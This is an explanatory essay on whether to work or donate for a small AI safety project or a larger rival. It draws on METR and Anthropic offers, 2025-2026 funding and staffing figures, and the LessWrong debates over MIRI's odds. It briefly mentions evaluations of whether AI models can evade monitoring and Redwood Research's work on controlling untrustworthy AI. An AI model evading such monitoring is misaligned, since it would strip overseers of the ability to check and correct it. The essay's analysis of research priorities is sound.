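# Choosing between an AI safety project and better-resourced alternatives

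## The choice, the organisations and the basic measures

People who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI have to decide where to put their work or money. AI safety includes research on making AI systems reliable and controllable, tests for dangerous abilities, and policy work meant to keep developers careful. Here, a project is any organised effort of this kind, whether it is a nonprofit, a company team or a government institute. The decision gets hard when the project a person favours is small and a larger rival has similar stated goals and far more staff, money or computing power.

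A hypothetical researcher has two job offers at the end of 2026. One is from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own and whether they can evade monitoring. The other is from the alignment team at Anthropic, the company that builds the Claude models. Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the team develops methods and data for training Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and tests whether its models stay that way.

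Base pay may not differ much between the offers. METR's March 2026 advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, offered $250,000 to $450,000 a year, with more for exceptional candidates, and METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI labs. The offers may differ more in company shares. But the researcher mainly wants to know which job would do more to make AI safe, and can't tell that from the pay or the job description.

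### Work, money and the kinds of larger rival

Giving work to a cause differs from giving money. A person can hold only one full-time job at a time, while a donor can split a gift among ten groups. The value of the work also depends on how well the person does it and whether another candidate might have taken the post, whereas a dollar buys the same whoever gives it. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, have little use for donations. Anthropic, for example, held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, as Fried reported in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (2026). So a donor mostly chooses among nonprofits, while a researcher can also choose a company or a government. Someone who works at a company can also donate part of their salary.

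At the moment people look scarcer than money, at least for groups that the big funders like. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) that there were more promising projects than people to work on them. For example, $52 million of its $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit, depends on hiring success and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Still, Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, even good ones, and money is as scarce as ever for the groups it refuses.

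Non-researchers face this choice too. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi (2026) that many organisations surveyed by the group name operations staff as their biggest shortage, and that communications and policy people are also badly needed.

A larger rival can be another safety group, a safety team inside an AI company, or a developer that hopes to build advanced AI first. If it is another safety group, the comparison is mostly about which group does the work better and which needs the next person more, because neither is building the technology they both worry about. A company safety team may do nearly identical research, but its employer sells AI models and competes to improve them. If the rival is a developer, the comparison also includes what the winner of the race would do with advanced AI.

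Stated goals do not distinguish these rivals. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, which most safety nonprofits could also adopt as their goal. A researcher who joins Anthropic's alignment team is also, to some degree, helping the developer, so a single offer can call for both comparisons.

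### How the question changed

In the 2000s the question was who would build general AI first. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that started in 2000 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), intended to build safe AI itself. In October 2000 it announced on its website a plan to create a true general intelligence. Its best guess was that the system would pass human level around 2008 or 2010, though it called the date "heavily contingent on funding levels". Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in 1999 that speed was essential, because he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. A donor who took this seriously had to ask whether a handful of people could outpace everyone else working on AI, and from 2010 to 2013 the institute's supporters and critics argued publicly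 about how likely that was.

Then AI developers began to include safety in their founding statements. OpenAI opened in 2015 as a nonprofit. Seven of its former employees founded Anthropic in 2021 (some accounts say 2020). Fortune reported that they left partly because they thought OpenAI was putting too much emphasis on commercial products. Pasricha reports in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that in 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770. Safety-minded researchers now had two well-funded alternatives that were hiring and had stated safety aims.

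The practical question became whether to join a frontier AI company. The recommendation in 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, heavily revised in August 2024) is "it's complicated": some of these jobs may be the best available for reducing risk, and others may do serious harm. MIRI, meanwhile, gave up the contest it had entered in 2000. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a public count of the field's staff, dates the end of MIRI's technical research to 2024 and lists a small MIRI advocacy operation from that year.

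Coefficient Giving wrote that many people, especially staff at frontier AI companies, could have more impact by starting their own projects, and in September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find and pay them. Nolan reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that Anthropic has become a public company worth $1 trillion and is losing early allies in the safety movement. Besides the two offers, a researcher choosing now has the option of founding a project, and funding for that is available.

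### The organisations in 2025 and 2026

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the AI safety field had about 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 did policy, advocacy and other non-technical work.

| Kind of organisation | Organisation | Technical safety staff | Policy and other safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
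| Company safety team | Anthropic | 40 | not listed |
| Company safety team | Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| Company safety team | OpenAI | 15 | 10 |
| Company safety team | Meta | 5 | not listed |
| Independent evaluator | METR | 31 | not listed |
| Independent evaluator | Apollo Research | 19 | not listed |
| Research nonprofit | FAR.AI | 15 | not listed |
| Research nonprofit | Redwood Research | 10 | not listed |
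| Research nonprofit | Epoch AI | 5 | 20 |
| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 25 |
| Government institute | European AI Office | not listed | 50 |
| Government institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | not listed | 10 |

By the table's count, the four company teams held about 15% of the world's technical safety researchers, which is probably too low. The counts are based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, plus an intuitive guess. Commenters on the post were surprised at how small the company figures were, and one put Google DeepMind's team at 40 or more. Another noticed that each revision had also raised the numbers for earlier years, and calculated that the current total might be short by 50 to 100%. The count also leaves out company employees who do safety work part of the time. The figures are a year old, and it is safer to read them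 as minimums.

Funding has grown faster than headcount since then. METR, one of the independent evaluators that test other organisations' models, raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to the job site Simplify's summary of an October 2026 CNBC report. Coefficient Giving recommended funding for two research nonprofits: more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, announced more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Resolution began in June 2026 and by July had a commitment of $160 million, which Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) put at around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI at its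 nonprofit launch.

Governments both employ researchers and fund them. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million grant programme that has chosen its first 60 recipients. The programme's backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business.

Most of the rest comes from philanthropists. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives these estimates for the largest funders, some of them best guesses from public information:

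| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |

Including the smaller funders, Manifund's list totals roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, though some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 figure, so a small project that it turns down has far fewer other potential funders than the length of the list suggests.

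Independence from AI companies is a matter of degree. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Resolution expects a wave of donations to follow Anthropic's share sale. Some funders try to limit such ties. Astralis accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving also invests in some AI companies, but by default it donates those shares to a malaria charity to keep its policy grants free of a financial interest. Inside and outside work have also become more alike. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like that of employees, on the principle that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. The researcher with two offers might therefore study the same Anthropic models in either job.

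The nonprofits are still much smaller than the companies. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026 and spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That is more than Manifund expects philanthropists to give to AI safety in all of 2026, although most of Anthropic's payroll does not go to safety. The gap in computing is even larger, with Fried reporting commitments of $637 billion.

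The same staff costs work out at about $99,000 per employee per month on September's headcount, and Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, put the figure slightly higher. This is a poor guide to what a safety researcher would get, because it averages everyone from sales to senior management and because personnel expense normally includes benefits, payroll taxes and share awards as well as salary. But it does suggest that the pay gap lies in the shares. Resolution, which has the largest technical safety grant Coefficient Giving has ever made, promises pay well above nonprofit norms but concedes that it will not match the shares that frontier companies offer.

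Headcount has also become a poorer measure of how much work an organisation can do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. It did not find six times the useful output, because people have to read and check what the agents produce, and human attention is now the bottleneck. Small groups can rent AI labour too, and Resolution plans to spend heavily on it. A larger rival's advantage then depends less on its headcount and more on how much computing it can afford and whether it has models better than the ones it sells.

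### Expected value, counterfactual impact and marginal value

Staff and budget figures describe what organisations have. Three measures help turn them into a judgement about what a contribution would do.

*Expected value* is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability: EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … . In an invented example, a project that has a 10% chance of a result worth 100 units, and otherwise achieves nothing, has an expected value of 10 units. Harmful outcomes have negative values. An estimate of the chance of success must specify which result counts as success. METR publishing a sound risk assessment and METR preventing a catastrophe would both count, but their probabilities are very different.

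*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens if a person contributes and what would happen otherwise. If the researcher would do work worth 10 units at Anthropic and the next candidate would do work worth 8 (these numbers are also invented), taking the job adds 2 units, not counting the value of what the other candidate does instead.

*Marginal value* is what one more person or dollar adds, as opposed to the average so far. Suppose a group of ten has produced 100 units and an eleventh member would raise that to 104. The average was 10 units per person, but the newcomer's marginal value is 4.

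Published figures on papers, staff and dollars nearly always support averages, but the researcher needs to know the marginal effect of one more person, which nobody publishes. In principle, the right comparison is between the expected value of the world in which the researcher joins METR and that of the world in which they join Anthropic. Nobody can calculate either value directly, so people who face the choice break it into smaller questions that evidence can help answer.

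- How likely is the small project to achieve a stated result when larger rivals are trying for it too, and can a very small chance be enough?
- How much would one more person or dollar add, and would someone else have supplied it?
- What has each organisation achieved so far?
- Does the larger group want the same outcome as the person who is thinking of joining it?
- Would joining feed a race, a competition between developers in which fear of falling behind reduces the care they take?
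- What can a person do inside a company that nobody can do from outside?

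## Estimating a small project's chance of success against larger rivals

In the 2013 thread *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a reader of LessWrong, a discussion site popular with MIRI's supporters, asked why Yudkowsky and others thought MIRI had a "medium" probability of success, and how they defined success. Yudkowsky answered that success most obviously meant building a Friendly AI, his term for an advanced AI whose goals are good for humanity. But he would not feel that MIRI had let its donors down if another group reused its work after it closed, or if future historians concluded that it had mattered in some more general way.

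A small project's chance of success can mean the chance that it builds safe AI before anyone else, that it produces results the eventual builder uses, or that it makes some lasting difference. The third chance is at least as high as either of the others, because achieving either would make a lasting difference. Being 80% of the way to a safe design might be worth a lot if a larger developer can take over the unfinished work. But if MIRI has to build the AI itself, a commenter called Furcas is right that this progress is worthless if a careless competitor finishes first and everyone dies.

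People in the thread gave numbers for quite different events:

| Participant | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, a MIRI donor | Humanity still exists in about 100 years | 10% |
| Yosarian2 | MIRI directly has a big impact | around 5% |
| Furcas | MIRI turns out to have been valuable, if the future goes well | more than 10%, maybe 50% |
| Carl Shulman, a MIRI research fellow | MIRI averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened | above zero but below 10% |

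Rain had offered the 10% as MIRI's chance of success, until another commenter noticed that the linked prediction was about human survival. Furcas's 50% looks like the most hopeful figure in the table, yet Furcas thought that MIRI and everyone else would almost certainly fail. The 50% applies only to the futures in which things go well:

P(good future and MIRI valuable) = P(good future) × P(MIRI valuable, given a good future)

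If the chance of a good future were 4% (an invented figure), the product would be 2%. Shulman's event is narrower still, because some of those good futures would have happened without MIRI. The commenter Kawoomba had a much looser standard and would have called MIRI valuable even if it only got someone like Bill Gates working on the problem a couple of years sooner.

Small projects today mostly aim to produce results that others will use. METR does not plan to build advanced AI, so the researcher choosing between METR and Anthropic needs to estimate the chance that a developer will act on METR's findings, not the chance that METR will build advanced AI before Anthropic does. In the disputes of 2010 and 2013, however, both sides kept returning to the most ambitious goal because the institute had announced it.

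### One in a billion

In 2010 a critic writing on LessWrong as multifoliaterose published a series of posts about the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). In the comments under one of them, *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, the critic told Yudkowsky that his chance of playing a critical role in a successful Friendly AI project was below one in a billion.

One commenter replied by splitting the claim into two parts: the chance that someone builds general AI in the not-too-distant future, and the chance that Yudkowsky holds one of the critical posts if they do. The commenter put the chance of general AI at 80%, but was willing to accept anything down to 1%, and thought a lower figure would show severe overconfidence. For the posts, the commenter assumed that there would be about ten and that they would go at random to people who might plausibly do the work:

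P = P(someone builds general AI) × (critical posts ÷ candidates)

With the 1% figure and ten posts, P drops to one in a billion only if there are 100 million candidates about as well qualified as Yudkowsky. The commenter counted 3.3 million people in all computing and mathematical occupations, which is probably an American figure, and guessed that one in a hundred of them had even heard of Friendly AI. Later in the exchange the critic heard a suggestion for a smaller pool, the people who had publicly said they would try to build one, which certainly had fewer than 1,000 members. The formula gives these results for each pool:

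| Candidates | Number | P if general AI has a 1% chance | P if it has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool needed to match the critic | 100 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 12.5 million |
| All computing and mathematical workers | 3.3 million | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 412,500 |
| Those who had heard of Friendly AI | 33,000 | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 4,125 |
| Those who had declared the aim | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 125 |

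The estimates in the second and last rows differ by a factor of more than 3,000 because they use different pools, and nothing in the argument shows which pool is right.

The critic noticed that the formula omits a factor, the chance that the AI is Friendly. The formula gives only the chance of a key post on whichever project builds general AI, and that project's AI might be dangerous. If the chance of Friendliness were 1% (again an invented figure), every entry in the table would fall a hundredfold, and the lowest estimate for the 3.3 million workers would be one in 3.3 billion, lower than the critic's. So the critic's number is not arithmetically absurd, but reaching it this way requires the most pessimistic value at every step, and the commenter had offered 1% as the lowest defensible figure for general AI, not as a best guess.

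The random draw is also doubtful. The critic, who knew pure mathematics well, thought that mathematicians' productivity varies over many orders of magnitude and expected the same of Friendly AI researchers. If a few exceptional people do nearly all the important work, everyone else has much less than an equal share of the chance. But someone who has given their whole career to the problem should have more than an equal share. Yudkowsky himself had objected to this sort of calculation in an early mailing-list message, *Re: Dispersing AIs throughout the universe*. He criticized assigning a "probability" without a theory strong enough to calculate it, spreading probability evenly over outcomes just because they look alike, and treating closely related events as independent. The same objections apply to his defender's ten randomly assigned posts.

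Another reader objected to the 1% floor because the probabilities that AI first appears in each period of the Earth's history can't add up to more than one, so most periods must get tiny probabilities. That is true of a fifty-year period picked at random, but it is a weak reason to assign a tiny probability to a period when thousands of people are trying to build AI. It does mean that "not too distant" needs a date, as the reader also said.

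A different commenter tried three factors: a 10% chance that general AI is feasible within a few decades, a 1% chance that a team of supergeniuses could then build the Friendly kind first, and a 10% chance that Yudkowsky could assemble such a team. The product is one in 10,000. The commenter added that a person who mostly trusts a gloomier model should still give this one some weight. With 90% of the weight on one in a billion and 10% on one in 10,000, the average is

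0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵

or about one in 100,000. To keep the average anywhere near one in a billion, a person could give the more generous model a weight of no more than about one in 100,000. The critic found this unconvincing and thought that similar remarks could justify nearly anything. There is something to that. The most generous model in the mixture sets the answer, so an enthusiast can raise the average by inventing a model, and the model needs some support before it earns even 10%. Still, one in a billion requires near-certainty that all such models are wrong, and the critic gave no argument strong enough for that.

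The critic's estimates were also hard to reconcile. The critic would raise the estimate from one in a billion to one in a million if Yudkowsky showed a strong ability to attract and work with collaborators, including leading academics. A commenter worked out that this implied a chance of at most one in 1,000 that Yudkowsky would ever show that ability, even though he already had a close collaborator and the institute had attracted visiting fellows and well-known academics as conference speakers. The critic then decided that one in a million had been far too high. When asked to break the estimate into parts, the critic said that intuition is often more reliable than explicit calculation for such questions. That may be true, but nobody has had practice judging one-in-a-billion chances.

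In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, written the following month, the critic narrowed the claim to an attempt by Yudkowsky and a dozen or fewer people to build, on their own, a Friendly AI that would then improve itself very rapidly. The claim did not cover Yudkowsky's networking and advocacy, which the critic said might be highly significant. The critic had also learned from Shulman about other activities at the institute that seemed valuable. The disagreement had therefore been partly about what each side meant. A dozen people are much less likely to build Friendly AI unaided than one of them is to be useful to someone else's project.

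### Finding a group to compare with

A reference class is a set of similar past cases whose success rate gives a starting estimate. The critic argued in 2010 that anyone who thinks Yudkowsky is likely to build Friendly AI must be able to name a group that includes him and whose members are likely to build it. The critic ruled out people in rich countries because they are not likely to build it, and programmers and people with AI doctorates because Yudkowsky was neither. People with very high IQs came closer, but most of them achieve nothing remarkable in technology.

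This demand is reasonable when someone claims that success is likely. It doesn't support a figure as low as one in a billion, because no group had ever built a Friendly AI and a record of no successes only shows that the rate is low. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, estimates the chance of success after n failures and no successes as 1/(n + 2). A thousand failures would give about one in 1,000, and it would take about a billion to reach one in a billion from the record alone.

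By 2013 the critics included Shulman, who worked at MIRI and thought its existence had reduced the risk of catastrophe. He objected to "medium" because he thought the whole cause of AI safety, over all the years to come, had a small-to-medium chance of making an enormous difference, and that MIRI's part had to be far smaller. MIRI was tiny compared with the world's AI researchers and governments. Its approach might prove irrelevant, AI might be too far off for its work to matter, other people might do the same work later, and some of its research might even speed up dangerous AI.

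Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know how to estimate such probabilities and distrusted the rules other people used. He said that every rule he knew of that put Friendly AI beyond him would, if applied even-handedly, also have ruled out Google and Apple. It would also have ruled out smaller "impossible" things he had already done, such as writing a hugely popular Harry Potter fan fiction and using it to recruit medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

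Shulman answered by applying start-up statistics, along with what is known about the founders and the opinions of top investors. He thought this would have given Apple's founders a medium chance of a pretty good success and between a one in 1,000 and a one in 100 chance of an enormous one. He added that Google's founders committed themselves heavily only once they had an algorithm with obvious commercial value. Yudkowsky had also chosen both companies as examples after they succeeded.

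Shulman has the stronger argument in this exchange, because low odds don't rule out success. If 10,000 founders each have a one in 1,000 chance of enormous success, about ten of them will succeed, and all ten can truthfully say that the statistics were against them. Apple's success is consistent with odds of one in 1,000, and would only refute a claim that such companies never happen.

Yudkowsky had a stronger argument when he insisted that surprising successes should change people's minds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that his fan fiction had a 20% chance of succeeding if he was extraordinarily able and a 1% chance otherwise. Its success then multiplies the odds that he is extraordinary by 20. If those odds began at one to 10,000, they are now one to 500, a big change that still leaves the conclusion unlikely. That conclusion is also about his general ability, and Friendly AI would be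 much harder than fan fiction and need different skills. Shulman also wanted to count the failures. He listed several, including a programming language called Flare, and recalled that Yudkowsky had tried a number of ways to recruit mathematicians, of which one worked and most wasted time.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples was Quixey, a search start-up. He had expected it to fail because the idea wasn't good enough. His colleague Michael Vassar had said it would succeed because its founder, Tomer Kagan, would succeed at anything he tried. By 2013 Quixey had got further than Yudkowsky had thought possible, and he concluded that Vassar could pick out exceptional people in advance. Shulman remembered Vassar saying similar things about a number of people and projects, most of which had not done as well as Quixey. Yudkowsky had not heard him say it about many. Quixey closed in 2017, which counts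 against Vassar's claim that Kagan would succeed at anything.

A reference class can take account of detailed evidence about a particular person. One participant had known Mark Zuckerberg at college and, before Facebook, had thought him the most promising entrepreneur they knew, based on his intelligence, drive and record in programming and business. Such evidence can justify high hopes for someone, and the participant asked what the equivalent was for MIRI. Wei Dai, a regular LessWrong contributor, suggested putting Yudkowsky in the class of philosophers who believe they have found the right answer to a philosophical problem, nearly all of whom turn out to be wrong or to have only part of it.

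### MIRI's share of the field and the care its rivals took

Shulman's other main argument was that, by the available objective indicators, MIRI seemed to have only a small share of the AI field's research capacity, adjusted for the quality of the researchers. Papers and citations are possible indicators, though both have problems. To win, MIRI would have to be far more productive than its size suggested.

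A simple race model shows how much more. Suppose each group's chance of finishing first is proportional to its rate of progress, and MIRI has 1 unit of capacity out of 1,000. With average productivity per unit, its chance is 0.1%. If each of its units does k times as much as everyone else's, its chance becomes

k ÷ (k + 999)

which reaches 10% when k is 111. These numbers are invented, but they show the kind of claim a "medium" probability involves. Being twice or even ten times as productive as other researchers would not be enough. Shulman made the same point with famous names: a team as productive as John von Neumann, Alan Turing or Albert Einstein would still not have a high probability of success.

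Yudkowsky answered by comparing MIRI only with other work on AI safety, and he thought almost nobody else was doing any. He wrote that it is hard to add much to the pull on a rope when many people are already pulling, but that this was "not a well-tugged rope". If only 1% of the other 999 units were working on safety, MIRI's 1 unit would be 1 out of about 11, or 9% of the safety effort, even if MIRI were not unusually productive. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) includes a similar reason for MIRI's turn to technical research that year, "since no one else will".

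Yudkowsky doubted that larger teams would solve the safety problem on the way to building AI. He thought mainstream researchers were pretty good at huge, straightforward projects, but he expected Friendly AI to involve many hidden mistakes, any of which would be fatal. More staff and money would not help a team that did not look for these mistakes, and he thought the mainstream had between a tenth and a hundredth of the care needed to avoid them all.

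The claim that 99% of the field ignores safety improves MIRI's odds of making the difference less than it first seems to. MIRI makes the difference only if it finishes a safe AI before a careless rival finishes an unsafe one, and only if nobody else would have built a safe one. The claim makes the second condition very likely, but it doesn't show that MIRI would finish first, and the other 99% are still competing on an easier task. A commenter called roystgnr noted at the time that the lack of anyone else doing the work was excellent evidence that MIRI's efforts would not be redundant, but no evidence that MIRI or anyone else would succeed. Experience in other fields wasn't encouraging either. One commenter pointed out that the world economy had come to depend on encryption schemes before anybody had proved them secure.

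Shulman also doubted that the larger teams' chances were so poor. Researchers can test copies of an AI, read its internal states and alter its motives, none of which they can do with a human. He argued that if 10 to 50 people could solve the safety problem in under 50 years, then 100 to 500 AI systems of modest ability running 1,200 times faster should be able to solve it in under a month. The speed accounts for most of that, since 50 years divided by 1,200 is about two weeks. A larger rival that started late could therefore catch up with a small group that had worked for decades. Wei Dai thought this risky because the AI systems might be good at technical problems but poor at philosophical ones, and because people could check very little of 50 years' work in a month.

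How much care companies take is partly an empirical question, and in 2013 there was little evidence to answer it. Shulman mentioned surveys in which AI experts' median answers rated existential catastrophe from AI as less likely than good outcomes. Yudkowsky had little reason to defer to those experts, because they belonged to the field he thought careless.

### Too many judgements in MIRI's favour

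An estimate like this depends on many separate questions. Shulman listed the difficulty of general AI and of Friendly AI, the competence of ordinary AI researchers and of governments, the productivity of a small MIRI team and of the rest of the world, whether there will be signs that AI is close, and how people will react to them. He thought Yudkowsky's opinions on nearly all of these questions made MIRI seem more important, while other people's opinions favoured MIRI on some questions but not on others.

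Modest disagreements compound quickly when an estimate multiplies several factors. If there are seven factors and one person makes each of them three times more favourable than another person does, their final answers differ by a factor of 3⁷, or 2,187, even if neither makes a glaring error at any step. A reader can therefore find each of Yudkowsky's opinions plausible and still have good reason to doubt the final estimate.

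The pattern doesn't prove bias, because the questions are not independent. Somebody who thinks most researchers are careless will naturally also expect governments to respond badly and warning signs to go unheeded. The people who found organisations to work on a problem also tend to be those who have concluded that it is urgent and neglected. Shulman allowed for some connection between the questions and admitted that someone could accuse him and his allies of a bias towards respectable, conservative views. He was still right to find the coincidence suspicious. The same check applies to a researcher at a frontier AI company whose opinions on AI timelines, the company's intentions and the value of inside work all favour staying.

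Shulman also recalled Yudkowsky saying that he needed to believe in his chances to work productively. Yudkowsky flatly denied that he would ever say this. A participant who had been present wrote that Yudkowsky had never endorsed believing something false, but had remarked that it would be hard to do top research while giving it a 1% chance of success. Yudkowsky called the question a waste of effort and a trap, since any honest answer would make him look arrogant. A donor can sympathise with that and still need the estimate, because other groups want the same money.

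### Tests that might have settled it

Yudkowsky asked what first achievement of his would show that Shulman's method was wrong. Shulman said he would stop complaining after two advances that leading AI researchers considered as big as Judea Pearl's work on causal networks. Yudkowsky thought this was far too much to ask, and wanted to know what a single advance would do. He argued that if Shulman's method made even one such advance very unlikely, a single advance would already be strong evidence against the method. He also thought that breakthroughs of that size might be too dangerous to publish.

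Shulman then suggested that a jury of AI experts compare the output of MIRI's workshops with work by researchers of similar or better credentials, as far as possible without knowing who had produced which work. If MIRI turned out to be many times more productive, he would accept that his model was badly wrong. This was the best proposal in the thread because it would have directly tested the disputed quantity, MIRI's productivity relative to its size, and the experts could have done it within a few years. It would not have shown whether other teams took enough care, or whether MIRI was working on the right problems.

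Yudkowsky rejected this standard. He thought academics were terrible judges of anything that lacked overwhelming evidence, and said that molecular nanotechnology and the preservation of people by freezing would also fail it. He did not particularly expect MIRI to meet it before the end of the world. Academics can overlook good work that is unfamiliar to them, but a donor who rejects the standard for that reason loses the most practical way of finding out whether MIRI is as good as it needs to be, and should be less confident that it is.

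Shulman also said he would update if Yudkowsky did well on technology questions in DAGGRE, a forecasting project with a prediction market. Yudkowsky was willing to take part if it took little effort and people promised in writing to make large donations if he succeeded, because he expected sceptics to explain away a good result. He had already scored 8 out of 8 on an 80,000 Hours quiz about common-sense judgements, and recalled getting 9 out of 10 right on questions where he was supposed to be 90% sure. Shulman predicted that other high scorers who knew machine learning well would give MIRI odds closer to his own than to Yudkowsky's. He admitted that DAGGRE's questions were mostly about the short term, so even an excellent score would be only weak evidence of skill at forecasting decades of basic science.

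Shulman also invited MIRI to list what it planned to attempt over the next one, three and five years, so he could pick an item and bet against it. A small project can easily make such a list, and a donor can ask for one. METR or a new nonprofit, for example, could state which results it expects to produce and which developers it expects to use them, with a probability for each.

Another commenter imagined a rich sponsor who would give to MIRI if an independent panel put its chance of reducing the risk at a few percent or more. Shulman doubted that any fairly chosen panel would agree to that. He said that if a credible one did, the sponsor would hardly matter, because MIRI could raise billions from Gates, Warren Buffett or national governments. Choosing the panel was difficult because MIRI's supporters wanted experts to spend hundreds of hours on the arguments first, and people willing to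 do that were mostly sympathetic already. Yudkowsky thought that experts who spent only an afternoon on the arguments would make up an answer on the spot and stick to it.

Some people in both disputes doubted that anyone needed an absolute number. A commenter called rwallace wrote in 2010 that nobody had the data to estimate MIRI's chance even to within ten orders of magnitude, and that a donor only needs to know whether a dollar helps or harms and which of two options helps more. Yudkowsky argued something similar in 2013. This is mostly right for choosing between a small project and a larger rival, because an error that affects both options equally cancels out. Uncertainty about when general AI will arrive cancels out in this way, but uncertainty about whether a dozen people can outwork a whole field still matters because it affects only the small project.

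### The likeliest winner is still unlikely

In the early 2010s, a person could reasonably have thought that Google was more likely than any other organisation to build advanced AI first, given its money, computers and researchers. People can easily confuse being the most likely winner with having a better than even chance of winning. Suppose someone gave Google a 15% chance, four other organisations 5% each, twenty more 1% each, and groups that did not yet exist the remaining 45%. With these invented numbers, Google is three times as likely to win as its nearest existing rival, but there is still an 85% chance that another group wins.

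Whether this matters depends on the kind of success a person wants. Someone who joined Google to be at the winning company would most likely have picked wrongly, though their 15% chance would have been much better than the 0.1% chance at a small project. Researchers would not have needed to pick a winner if any developer could use their work. Suppose a method that only Google could use had a 20% chance of adoption there. With a 15% chance of Google winning, the method would have a 3% chance of being used by the winner, the same as a published method with a 3% chance of adoption by whichever company won. A small group can therefore compete with a team inside Google by publishing work that other developers can use, though a team at Google could gain the same advantage by publishing.

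### What happened next

The share reserved for groups that did not yet exist turned out to be important, because OpenAI and Anthropic came later and now compete with Google at the frontier. This partly supports Yudkowsky, since a rule that dismissed every small newcomer in 2013 would have missed two of the most important AI companies of 2026. But both companies got there by growing into larger rivals themselves, not as a dozen people working alone.

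MIRI gave up technical research without having built a Friendly AI, which is only weak evidence in the sceptics' favour. Someone who gave MIRI a 10% chance of success gave it a 90% chance of failure, while the critic of 2010 thought failure practically certain. The failure was therefore only 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, times as likely on the critic's view. One project's failure is too little evidence to distinguish a chance of one in ten from one in a billion, so it doesn't vindicate the lower estimate.

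Other predictions give more evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement. The nanotechnological war he had expected did not happen, and human-level AI did not arrive on his institute's original schedule. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which criticises his forecasting record, calls its own examples "cherry-picked" and does not claim they are representative. The failed predictions are a reason to trust his estimates less, but nobody can calculate his success rate without also counting the predictions that came true.

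Yudkowsky claimed that no one else would do the work, but many people now work on AI safety full-time, some of them at the large companies he had expected to neglect it. Shulman had warned in 2013 that future efforts of this kind would reduce MIRI's own contribution. The more important part of Yudkowsky's argument was that the companies would not take enough care to avoid a fatal mistake. That is still in dispute, and the fact that they employ safety researchers does not settle it. Shulman's idea that AI systems would do much of the work looks more plausible now that AI agents at Anthropic work more hours than its employees do. Wei Dai's worry has held up too, since people there can't check the results as fast as the agents produce them.

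MIRI made a far larger lasting difference than its critics' numbers would suggest if they were misread as estimates of its total effect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in general AI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. These effects came through networking and advocacy, which the critic of 2010 had set aside while noting that they might be very significant. The effects may also have been harmful by Yudkowsky's own standards, because Altman was arguing that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of general AI. Wei Dai and Shulman had both raised the possibility of harm from MIRI's research in 2013. An estimate of a project's chance of making a difference has to include possible harm and give it a negative value.

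## Whether a very small chance of success is enough

Some donors answer these doubts about the odds by saying that the odds hardly matter. If a project might save everyone, they think it deserves support even when its chance of success is minute. The argument goes like this:

1. Preventing a catastrophe from AI would be worth an enormous amount, because it would save everyone alive and everyone who could live later.
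2. The project has some chance of preventing one, and nobody can show that the chance is zero.
3. People should choose the option with the highest expected value.
4. A tiny chance of something so valuable has a higher expected value than any safer use of the same effort, so the project should get the effort.

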